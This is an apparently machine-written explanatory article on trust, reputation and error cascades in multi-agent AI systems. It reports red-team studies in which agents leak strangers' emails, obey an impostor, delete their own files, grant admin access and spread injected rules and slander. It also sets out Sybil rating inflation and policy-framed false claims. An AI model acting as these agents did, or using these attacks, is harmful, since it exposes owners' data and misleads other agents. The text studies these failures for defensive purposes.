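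The owner of a checking agent can measure how many errors it misses by planting known errors in the work it checks. If the agent finds 14 of 20, it misses about 30% of errors of that kind, though natural errors may be harder to spot. An early study cited in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) inserted errors into 13 short papers, and GPT-4 found them in 7. The owner should repeat the test whenever the model changes, since a new version may judge the same work differently.

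Checkers can also be biased. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested whether AI judges treat reviews by models from their own family differently. The average difference was about 1.3 percentage points on astrophysics papers and almost zero on machine-learning papers. But the test can't detect a preference that all the families share, such as one for a certain prose style. *Position*, a 2026 paper against automating peer review, found that rewriting a paper with a language model could raise its scores from AI reviewers.

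Reviewers should also judge the work before they learn who wrote it or what others think of it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI judges preferred answers labeled as coming from a human or an expert, but didn't mention the label in their reasons. When Wei's reviewers read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

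### When is it enough to check a sample?

Checking every result can take as much work as producing it, so a checker may examine a random sample instead. If a share p of the results is bad, a sample of n results contains at least one bad one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for best-of-N. With 5% of results bad, 60 checks find at least one 95% of the time, whether there are ten thousand results or a million. A checker that notices only half of the bad results it examines needs about 118 checks for the same 95% chance. But if only one result in 10,000 is bad, 60 checks have a 0.6% chance of finding one. Sampling is good for judging whether a worker is generally reliable, and for work where a few errors do little harm. It isn't enough for tasks like deleting backups, where a single missed mistake can be disastrous.

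Sampling can also deter cheating. Suppose a provider saves an amount g each time it cheats unnoticed and loses an amount L each time a check catches it. Cheating doesn't pay if the probability of a check is above

g / (g + L)

If a provider gains 10 cents by cheating on a job (g) and loses $10 if caught (L), checking 1% of jobs is enough. The client must choose the sample after the provider has submitted its results, or the provider can do only the sampled jobs honestly. The penalty must also be real, so the provider needs a deposit or a reputation worth protecting. Penalties don't prevent honest mistakes, so the client has to estimate the rate of those from the sample.

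## How can an agent tell whom to trust?

Suppose an agent that buys stock for a shop gets a message from an agent claiming to work for one of the shop's suppliers. The sender wants the shop to pay future invoices into a new bank account. The shop's agent needs to know who the sender is, whether the supplier has authorised it to change payment details, and whether the account really belongs to the supplier. Each question needs its own answer, because the supplier's genuine agent may be authorised to change payment details and still give the wrong account if somebody lied to it.

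### Identity, authority and honesty

An agent can prove its identity with a private key. The other side picks a random number, the agent signs it, and the other side checks the signature with the matching public key. With a decentralised identifier, like those in ANP, this works without a central registry.

To prove its authority, the agent needs a delegated credential, which is a statement that the supplier has signed. It might allow the holder of a certain key to send invoices of up to $5,000 until the end of the year. Ordinary software can compare each request with the credential, so the shop can reject the new bank account before a language model reads the message. This works only if the shop already knows the supplier's public key and can check whether a credential has been cancelled.

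Neither method shows that the sender is honest, because a dishonest sender can sign a false claim. If the shop can't check the claim itself, it can look at the sender's record with other clients, or demand a deposit that the sender forfeits for misconduct. The deposit may have to be much larger than the gain from cheating. If an agent gains $100 by cheating, keeps the money even if caught, and has a 20% chance of being caught, cheating is profitable on average unless the deposit is at least $500.

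In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, one contributor proposed that agents pay a deposit when they register, with larger deposits for agents that want more valuable tasks. Another contributor described a working system in which an agent locks up a deposit before it returns a result. Anyone may then dispute the result, and the loser forfeits its deposit. The system settles disputes by refereed re-execution, so it suits computations that a referee can repeat exactly. It cannot check a claim about a bank account. Requiring a deposit also shuts out honest agents whose owners cannot afford one.

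### InterSAGE: identity and permissions

InterSAGE, designed by Zou and colleagues, gives each agent an Agent Identity Card that records the developer, a fingerprint of the agent's code, the person or firm operating it, and the setting in which it runs. The Global Agent Registry checks these details and signs the card, so someone who breaks into the operator's account can't pass off different code as the developer's.

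The card also lists the most that the agent may ever do. When two agents meet, they verify each other's cards, and the session allows only what both cards and the responding agent's own policy permit:

S(session) = S(policy) ∩ S(A) ∩ S(B)

For example, suppose the shop's agent may read catalogues, place orders and make payments, while the supplier's agent may read catalogues, place orders and issue refunds. Their session covers only reading catalogues and placing orders. The supplier's policy can narrow this further, for instance by refusing agents from unknown developers. An agent can issue a card to a helper, but only with permissions it has and for no longer than its own card lasts. Cancelling a card also cancels every card issued under it. Taken literally, the formula prevents an agent from hiring another to do something outside its own permissions, though that is a common reason for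 hiring one.

The design assumes that the registry is honest, that its main key is safe, and that the cryptography is sound. It also relies on a protected program, the kernel, which holds each agent's private key and must never sign anything without authorisation. An attacker who takes control of the language model can't steal the key, but can still misuse the agent's permissions, and the log of those actions will carry valid signatures.

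Two steps of the published handshake also look weak. Each kernel signs a random number it chose itself. The checking side should choose the number, or an attacker may be able to replay an old reply. The two sides then compute a "shared secret" from numbers and signatures they have just exchanged, so anyone who can read that traffic can compute it too. Zou and colleagues leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later papers, where they may fix this.

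### ERC-8004: a public record of ratings

InterSAGE has little to offer on whether an agent does good work. ERC-8004, the draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, tries to cover this as well. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links to a file with its description and addresses, such as the location of its Agent Card.
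- The Reputation Registry stores ratings from clients. Any account may rate any agent, except that an agent's owner and operators may not rate it themselves.
- The Validation Registry records checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job and lose a deposit if it reports dishonestly, or verify a cryptographic proof of which model ran.

*What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the identity and reputation registries now run on more than twenty networks, but that the developers withdrew the validation registry for further work. The official deployment therefore has no registry for checking results directly, and clients have to rely on ratings.

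The standard relies on other services to identify trustworthy reviewers. An earlier version on Ethereum's site required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it, but according to its text, fake reviewers could still inflate scores. The deployed version dropped that requirement, which at least stops an agent from preventing critics from rating it.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three networks up to mid-May:

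| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
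| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. Some of these reviewers may be honest, since strangers who bought currency from the same exchange could also share a source. Flagged ratings didn't always raise an agent's score. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of this activity may be automated rating that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. Either way, a client can learn very little about an agent's work from most of these scores.

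### How fake reviewers defeat an average

In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by creating many false identities. Suppose an agent has 20 honest ratings that average 60 out of 100, and clients hire only agents with an average of 90 or more. Xiong and colleagues give the number of top ratings it needs, where n is the number of existing ratings, m their average and τ the target:

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

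Raising the average to 90 here would take 20 × 30 / 10 = 60 fake ratings, which would cost about 16 cents to submit at the median cost on Base. The attack can be even cheaper because the deployed contract doesn't limit ratings to 100, so a single rating of 690 would also raise the average to 90.

Xiong and colleagues recommend enforcing a range and using a median or a trimmed average. A median resists the rating of 690, but in this example it is weaker than an average against many fake reviewers, because 21 ratings of 100 outnumber the 20 honest ones and move the median to 100.

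Charging for identities works better. If every reviewer must pay a $5 fee, the 60 fake reviewers cost $300, which isn't worth paying to win a $100 job but may be for a $10,000 one. The attacker can also use the same 60 accounts to promote a thousand agents, which reduces the fee to 30 cents per agent, so the charge should rise with the number or value of the ratings. Honest clients have to pay too, and many would rather not leave a rating. A refundable deposit is easier on them, but it deters attackers only if somebody can detect fake reviewers and take their deposits.

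### When the record belongs to an older version

Even honest ratings can mislead, because an agent's behavior depends on its model, prompt and tools, and its owner can replace any of these overnight without changing the agent's name. Anthropic's game-building experiment showed that even successive models from one developer can differ greatly in how they work with other agents. A good record earned with one model may therefore be of little use in predicting how the agent will behave after a switch to another.

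An average rating responds slowly to such a change. Suppose an agent has 500 ratings averaging 95, then its prompt changes and its next 50 ratings average 50. Its overall average is still 91. Giving more weight to recent ratings exposes the drop sooner, but it also lets an attacker shift the average with fewer fake ratings.

Owners can also sell an ERC-8004 identity together with its ratings, so a dishonest buyer can start with a good record. InterSAGE's fingerprint would expose a change to the agent's code, but many agents call a model on another company's servers, and that company could update the model without changing the agent's code. Attaching each rating to an exact version of the model, prompt and code would make records more informative, but every update would leave the agent with hardly any ratings.

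### Four scouts and a liar

An agent can also judge its sources by comparing what they report. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts, each reporting on part of that world. One scout told lies that mattered to the decisions, at a rate the experimenters set. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so lies would eventually contradict honest reports.

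Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, and "Learn who lies" ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. On the route decisions, Claude Mythos 5 stayed about 85% correct as lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the better policy, and the ranking was similar in the other scenarios.

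Real sources can be harder to judge than these scouts. A scout with a 10% chance of lying at each of 12 decisions tells no lies 28% of the time, in which case the listener has nothing to detect. A liar could also tell the truth until an important decision comes up. The "learn who lies" policy works because only one scout lies. Two liars that agree with each other could get an honest scout excluded. Byzantine bounds address this kind of problem.

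If suspicious agents ignore any report that a second source hasn't confirmed, they will also ignore every fact that only one agent holds. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks, groups went wrong partly because agents gave too little weight to such facts. If one agent reports that a dam is about to release water and three others know nothing about it, the report may be a lie or the most important fact in the discussion, and an agent can't tell which by counting sources.

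Anthropic concludes that making an agent more trusting or more suspicious of every report fixes one problem but worsens the other. However, Mythos 5 had the best results on the hidden-profile tasks and also held up well against the lying scout, so a capable model can improve at both. The listener needs a reason to treat particular reports differently. It can ask how the source knows, check a part of the claim that is easy to verify, or consider whether the source gains anything from being believed. It can also keep separate records for each subject, since a source that is reliable about roads may be useless on prices.

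### Whose orders do agents follow?

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested trust in a messier setting. In February 2026, they ran six agents with email accounts, chat channels, lasting memory and access to a command shell, a text interface for running programs. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Each agent had an owner, but for two weeks twenty researchers could also contact the agents and try to make them misbehave.

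The agents did most of what strangers asked as long as it didn't look harmful. One researcher said his request was urgent and got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, with senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to give the same researcher a Social Security number, but forwarded the whole email that contained it when he asked for that instead. Better proof of identity wouldn't have helped, because he never pretended to be the owner. The agents lacked a firm rule about what someone other than the owner may request.

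In another case, a researcher impersonated the agent's owner by adopting the owner's display name. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher, it compared account numbers and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the researcher administrative access. Software that checked the account number on every request would have prevented this.

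Even when the agents were right, their checks were sometimes unreliable. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor controlled the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly dismissed the email, but they checked with the owner through that same chat account. An impostor in control of the account would have given the same reassurance. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further evidence.

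Instructions hidden in messages or documents can also pass from agent to agent. One agent adopted rules from a document controlled by someone who wasn't the agent's owner, then shared the document with another agent without being asked. Agents refused several other attempts to make them spread harmful instructions. Shapira and colleagues argue that the weakness is structural, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Signatures can't remove this weakness, since a trusted agent may sign and forward instructions it should not have obeyed. Limits on what the agent's software will carry out offer better protection, because they apply whatever the model has read.

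Agents also passed on opinions about people. One agent warned another that a researcher was making suspicious requests to both of them. The second agent promised to stop complying, although Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in its memory files. In a later test, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner and made up an accusation against someone, which the agent emailed to its contacts. Agents that informally share opinions about people can therefore spread slander in much the same way as useful warnings.

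These cases show that such failures occur, but not how often. The agents had unusually broad access, and untrusted people could message them directly, which the makers of OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on, advise against.

### The case for and against open reputation

Without a shared record, an agent meeting a stranger can rely only on its own experience or a company's registry. The registry may not help it decide whom to trust. Kang and Diponegoro point out that Amazon's registry for business agents handles permissions and logs but has no trust scores. An open record lets a new client learn from other clients' experience, and no single company can delete bad reviews. It also lets outsiders look for abuse. Xiong and colleagues could identify suspicious reviewers only because the ratings and payments were public.

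Many of the present failures have known remedies. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces the average with a network of limited trust. Each agent extends trust, measured in dollars, to agents it knows, and a client can pay a stranger only through a chain of agents with enough trust left. If honest agents extend $10 of trust to each of two dishonest agents, honest clients can have at most $20 at risk, even if the dishonest agents create 10,000 more identities and vouch for one another. Each payment reserves part of the trust along its path. A good or neutral review releases that trust, and a bad review uses it up permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit.

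These remedies give up much of the system's openness. AgentValve has to start from a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, and somebody must choose them. Newcomers need a connection to one of those agents, directly or through a chain of others, before they can get work. A dishonest agent can also do good work until clients trust it more, and then cheat. Authorising a payment costs roughly 4 to 21 cents at Ethereum's prices, which is a lot in this market. Xiong and colleagues estimate that the median agent with traceable payments on Base had received only 70 cents in total.

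Xiong and colleagues also recommend requiring proof of payment with each rating, but this gives less protection than it seems to. An attacker can pay its own agent from a second account and get the money back, so the proof costs little more than the transaction fee. Even an honest, paying client may be unable to judge the work. Someone who commissions a summary of forty papers can rate its clarity and speed, but may never learn that it left out the most important paper.

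Open ratings are therefore most useful for small, frequent jobs with results that clients can check and a cap on losses, so that clients can tolerate an occasional cheat. Zhang and colleagues report that more than 550,000 agents had registered on blockchain markets by October. Far fewer were probably ready to take on work, since Xiong and colleagues found in May that only a small share of services worked.

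## How does one agent's error become the whole system's failure?

An agent that accepts a false claim may build on it and pass it to other agents, which may do the same. This is an error cascade, and it can spread one mistake through the whole group's work. Groups also fail in more ordinary ways, such as repeating steps or stopping too early.

### What goes wrong in practice

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied logs from seven popular agent systems. Human experts read 150 logs and sorted what went wrong into 14 kinds of failure. A language model then applied their list to more than 1,600 logs. The systems failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists how common each kind of failure was:

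| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

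Several of these failures have little to do with being in a group, since a lone agent can also repeat steps or act against its own reasoning. Withholding information made up only 0.85% of failures, and ignoring another agent's input made up 1.9%. The first figure is probably too low, because someone reading a log can easily miss a fact that an agent never mentioned.

The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the failure rates are out of date, though newer agents can still fail in the same ways. Meiklejohn thinks the coordination failures are the hardest to fix. Better prompts can help with design failures, but they don't help much when agents misjudge what other agents need to know.

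*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from forecasting. In one, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found real evidence.

### Planting faults on purpose

Logs of failed runs don't show whether a particular error caused the failure. To find out, researchers can plant an error in a task that a system normally solves. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 kinds of fault in three systems, using GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, both now old models. The table gives the share of normally solved tasks that two of the systems still solved with a planted fault. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents judges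 each answer and can send it back for correction.

| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't work | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Conflicting or vague instructions | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent blindly | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's correction loop for its better results. That is plausible, but the two systems also had different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. The scores for vague instructions don't measure only robustness, because if "sort by revenue" becomes "organise the data appropriately", the agents can't know what the user wanted unless they ask.

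In the last test, the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept all answers without checking, then planted errors in the answers. GPT-5 mostly obeyed, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway. DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, did better only because it disobeyed, and a model that does this may also ignore good instructions.

Lost messages can be as harmful as false ones. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 29,000 times, mostly with messages that were missing, late or damaged. A flat group succeeded in 53% of the runs with faults, while a sequence and a hierarchy each succeeded in about 3%. Nearly all of this advantage came from the last handover, where evidence goes to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. In the flat group, that agent could often get the evidence by another route. Among the failures with complete records, 21% gave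 no immediate sign that anything was wrong, and the figure was 76% when part of a message was missing.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, by contrast, found that a hierarchy did best. The hierarchy's performance fell by 5.5% when some agents made mistakes, while two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. The faults were different here, because messages arrived but contained errors. A second route helps when a message gets lost, but an agent has to check a message to catch an error in it. The hierarchy also had two lower-level agents that talked to each other, so each could catch the other's mistakes.

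### A model of how a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on the claim, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. For example, an agent that reads an outdated notice about where data is stored, and then writes code that uses the old location, has adopted the notice's claim.

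The model has three ingredients:

- β, the transmission probability, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim gets a given reader to adopt it in one round.
- δ, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it in one round.
- A, the connection matrix, is a table of who reads whom. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, and 0 otherwise.

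Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. In the next round it is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that already believed the claim and still do. The second covers agents that newly adopt it. The product Π is the chance that an agent is persuaded by none of the agents it reads, assuming each attempt is independent.

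Early on, hardly any agent has adopted the claim. Then 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1, and the chance that at least one neighbour succeeds is close to the sum of the separate chances. If s(t) is the list of all the probabilities and I is the identity matrix, the rule becomes

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ) I + βA] s(t)

Multiplying by this matrix again and again makes the probabilities grow or shrink by a factor that settles at 1 − δ + βρ(A). Here ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A in size. It is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each extra step. The claim spreads if the growth factor is above 1, which means

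βρ(A) > δ

In a full mesh of six agents, each agent is connected to the other five, so ρ(A) = 5. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to mesh groups. That makes βρ(A) 1.85, or 74 times δ, and the early growth factor about 2.8. If one agent starts with the claim, then under the full rule an average of 2.8 agents hold it after one round, 4.8 after two and 5.7 after three.

Faster recovery alone wouldn't prevent this. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round (δ = 1), each would first pass it to 1.85 others on average. At that recovery rate, β would have to fall below 0.2 to stop the growth in this mesh.

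### Where the model breaks down

An error can spread through a one-way chain, even though the condition implies that it can't. Every route ends at the last agent, so ρ(A) = 0, and the condition then rules out spread however high β is. The fitted β for a chain of five was 0.92. With one attempt at each handover, a false claim from the first agent would reach the fifth 0.92⁴ = 72% of the time. In the experiment, 92% of agents had the planted text by the end.

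The growth condition fails for a chain because it tests whether a claim keeps multiplying as it circulates, and a chain has no loops. The claim would eventually die out if the first agent dropped it, but by then the last agent may have delivered the wrong answer. In a chain, the chance that the claim reaches the last agent before the work is finished matters more than the claim's growth rate. Xie and colleagues fit chains with the full update rule, which doesn't have this problem, and call the growth condition a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

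The fitted numbers also have weaknesses. The researchers planted a random codeword in a mesh of five agents and counted which agents repeated it, which measures copying better than belief. β was similar in logs from their attack experiments, at 0.36 and 0.27 for two mesh frameworks. The low recovery rates are more doubtful because the researchers had little chance to see recovery. Once every agent had repeated the codeword, they counted all of them as having it for the remaining rounds.

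Experiments on six popular frameworks, each running three or four agents, show how easily errors can spread. In each framework, researchers gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. Every agent adopted it in five of the frameworks, including some with an agent assigned to review the work.

In two star-shaped groups, an error that started in the central agent reached every agent, while one that started in an outer agent reached only 10% of agents in one group and 16% in the other. A false claim inserted without explanation rarely affected the final result, but adding phrases such as "per company policy" raised the success rate to between 85% and 100% in five of the six frameworks. So β depends on how believable the claim looks and isn't a fixed property of a model.

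### Tracking where claims came from

Xie and colleagues also built defensive software that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims and their sources. The software forwards claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and forwards the rest of the message.

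The software has three modes for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts:

| Mode | Treatment of unconfirmed claims | Runs with no false claim in the result | Tokens per usable, correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Forward them with a warning | 89% | 21,000 |
| Balanced | Check those from central agents | 93% | 31,000 |
| Strict | Check all of them | 94% | 58,000 |

Without the defence, only about 2% of runs avoided the planted claim, and each run used 7,400 tokens. The defence uses roughly three to eight times as many tokens and raises the average time from 41 seconds to between 150 and 218 seconds.

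The 89% figure is an average over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. In the LangGraph framework, Speed mode protected only 58% of runs against claims framed as company policy. The software checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so it would probably do worse on a new project where nobody has collected the facts beforehand. If a false claim gets into the confirmed record, the software will block true claims that contradict it.

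Enforcement was essential, because when the researchers left detection on but stopped the software from blocking messages, only 3% of runs escaped the false claim, despite heavy token use. Blocking whole messages was a poor substitute for removing single claims. AGrail, which blocks whole messages, kept the false claim out of 79% of results but produced a usable, correct result in only 11% of runs.

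### How many links are safe?

Agents need links to pool what they know, but errors can travel along the same links. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a network can be accurate and still contain errors. For accuracy, each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and those of its k neighbours. For containment, the number of other agents to which each mistaken agent spreads its error must be below 1:

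R = q × τ × k

Here τ is the average exposure a mistaken agent causes through each link before somebody corrects it, and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error.

Their example has 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. To be right 90% of the time by majority vote, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12, whether that is safe depends on q:

| Chance that an exposed agent adopts the error | Neighbours each agent can have without the error growing | Neighbours that meet both requirements |
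|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Any number | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | Up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | Up to 12 | None |

In the last case, rearranging the links can't help. The agents would have to become more accurate or more sceptical, or correct errors sooner.

These limits assume that each new link adds communication. If an agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, each link weakens as the agent gains neighbours, and R stays the same. A designer therefore can't tell from a network diagram alone how risky extra links are.

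Niu and colleagues tested the idea with six agents running grok-4.3. A planted error spread to an average of 0.67 neighbours when each agent had two, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. That is a third of the neighbours each time, which the design made likely. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own source and the mistaken neighbour were, and the neighbour looked more reliable to two of the six agents. The model followed those numbers, so the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often agents adopt errors in ordinary work.

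The accuracy requirement also assumes that agents make independent mistakes, so for copies of one model, 16 neighbours may not be enough.

The position of the unreliable agents can matter more than the number of links. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had already agreed on one of two words. They then replaced some with agents that always used the other word, and measured how many it took to switch the whole population. In a network where a few agents had many links, the median share needed was 3% if the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest links. Agents that copy their neighbours can therefore be far easier to sway than a group running a Byzantine algorithm, which can withstand almost a third of its members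 lying.

Sparse networks took up to twelve times as long to agree. With most models, they were also easier to sway than a full mesh, so fewer links aren't always safer. With Llama 3.1 70B, however, sparse networks were harder to sway in some cases.

The simulation used response patterns extracted from four older models, including GPT-4o, instead of live agents. Neither word was true or false, and agents scored points for matching each other. An agent with evidence for its answer might be harder to sway. Still, errors at the centre did the most damage both here and in the star-shaped groups, which is a good reason to check central agents first.

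### Errors that appear everywhere at once

Agents can make the same mistake without passing it to one another. Suppose a hundred agents convert a customer's dates and all misread 3/4 as 3 April instead of 4 March. The error was transmitted if one agent misread the date and the others copied its table. If each agent misread it on its own, this is a correlated failure, which can come from a shared model, prompt or document.

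Transmitted and correlated errors need different remedies. Isolating the first agent early could have stopped a transmitted error, but isolating all hundred agents wouldn't help with a correlated one, because each would still misread the date. Isolation might even make things worse if one agent has seen a document that explains the format and can no longer tell the others.

To guard against correlated failures, a group needs more varied agents or an outside check, such as software that compares the dates with the customer's own calendar. The codeword experiments can't measure this kind of failure, because no agent would come up with a random codeword on its own.

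To tell transmitted errors from correlated ones, a developer can run the same agents with messaging turned off. If 4% of isolated agents make a mistake and 40% of communicating agents do, messages probably account for most of the errors. If both figures are 40%, cutting links won't help. The developer can also check the order of events in the logs. A transmitted error appears first in one agent and then in the agents that read its messages, while a correlated error can appear in agents that have had no contact.

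The two can also combine. A mistake that seems plausible to one copy of a model will probably seem plausible to another copy that reads it, which raises β. Copies that start with different answers may then persuade each other to adopt the same wrong one.

Backup routes for messages have a similar limit. Zhou and colleagues found that agents could recover lost evidence as long as one route to it still worked, but not when the same fault hit every route.

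### Finding the agent at fault

To repair a system, its developer needs to know which agent caused a failure and at which step. The usual test is whether correcting an error would have turned the failure into a success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark based on this test. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time.

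Later methods do better but are still unreliable. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several, including A2P, which has a language model reason about how a run would have gone if a step had been different. Its developers reported that it found the right step in 47% of automatically generated logs and 29% of logs from hand-built systems. Another, AgenTracer, is a small model trained on runs with planted faults or replayed steps. Most methods use only the log, not a map of who could message whom, although such a map would rule out agents that the error couldn't have come from.

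Labelled examples are scarce because a person may have to read a long log to find one mistake. *Aegis* avoids this by planting errors in successful runs, which produced 9,533 examples where the faulty agent is known. However, planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. Practical tools are also limited. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that plants faults and records what follows, but it doesn't rank the likely causes, so developers have to read the logs themselves.

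Replaying a run from different points is more direct than reading the log, but it takes more computation. If a developer tries a correction at each step of a 200-step run, with five repeats because the models vary, that requires 1,000 partial runs. If someone can tell whether the work is already wrong at a given step, the halving search used in refereed re-execution can find the first error in about eight checks. This works for a program with good tests but is much harder for a research plan, which may look fine until the end.

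Sometimes no single agent causes a failure, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* allows several causes per failure. If one agent gets the price wrong and another gets the quantity wrong, correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong total, so the counterfactual test identifies neither agent as a cause. The test can also fail to identify any agent in a correlated failure, because correcting one of a hundred copies may not change the outcome. The fault then lies in the shared model, prompt or document, which a search for a single faulty agent would miss.

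### Timeouts, budgets and rollback

Software can limit the damage from some failures without diagnosing them first. Agents repeating steps or not recognizing when to stop accounted for 28% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded. A limit on time, steps or tokens ends such runs, though it doesn't complete the task. Ordinary code can also handle faults in message delivery. In Jia and colleagues' tests, MetaGPT still solved over 93% of its usual tasks when messages were duplicated, sent in circles or delivered to the wrong agents, because its software filters messages before an agent reads them.

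The limits are hard to set. If a timeout is too short, another agent may redo a slow agent's work, and both may then carry out the same action. A budget for each agent doesn't limit the group's total if agents can create helpers with new budgets, so helpers have to draw on their creator's budget. Neither limit catches a false claim that arrives on time in a short message.

Once somebody finds such a claim, the group has to undo what followed from it. It can do this by rollback, which means returning to a saved state from before the error. Correcting the error earlier leaves less to undo. When Xie and colleagues corrected a planted error at the second message, an average of one round of work contained it, compared with 3.9 rounds when they waited until the sixth.

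Suppose an error enters at 10:00 and an agent notices it at 15:00. Returning the whole group to its 10:00 state discards five hours of everyone's work. If the group has recorded where each claim came from, it can discard only the work that depends on the false claim. This preserves much of the work in a group with few links between agents, but in a full mesh, most of the work may depend on the false claim after a few rounds.

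Restoring files also doesn't undo actions in the outside world. If an agent books a hotel based on a wrong date, the group has to cancel the booking and may have to pay a fee. The group can't take back an email that someone has read. Agents should therefore check the claims behind such an action before taking it, even if they don't check steps that are easy to reverse.

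## What happens when agents' goals conflict?

Agents can read every message correctly and still fail as a group because they want different things. A shopper's agent wants a low price and a retailer's agent wants a high one, and even agents with one owner can receive contradictory instructions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures between agents into three kinds:

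| Failure | What the agents want | Should they cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same thing | Yes | Two cars make way for an ambulance on opposite sides |
| Conflict | Different things | Yes | Fishing fleets empty a lake they share |
| Collusion | Usually different things, with a shared gain at someone else's expense | No | Rival shops agree to keep prices high |

The ambulance example comes from an experiment in which Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. Drivers pull over to opposite sides under the two sets of rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The lake example comes from a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources. Even the most advanced models avoided a collapse only 54% of the time.

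Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent may be better at gaining at others' expense. Making each agent faithful to its user doesn't solve this, since the users' interests may clash.

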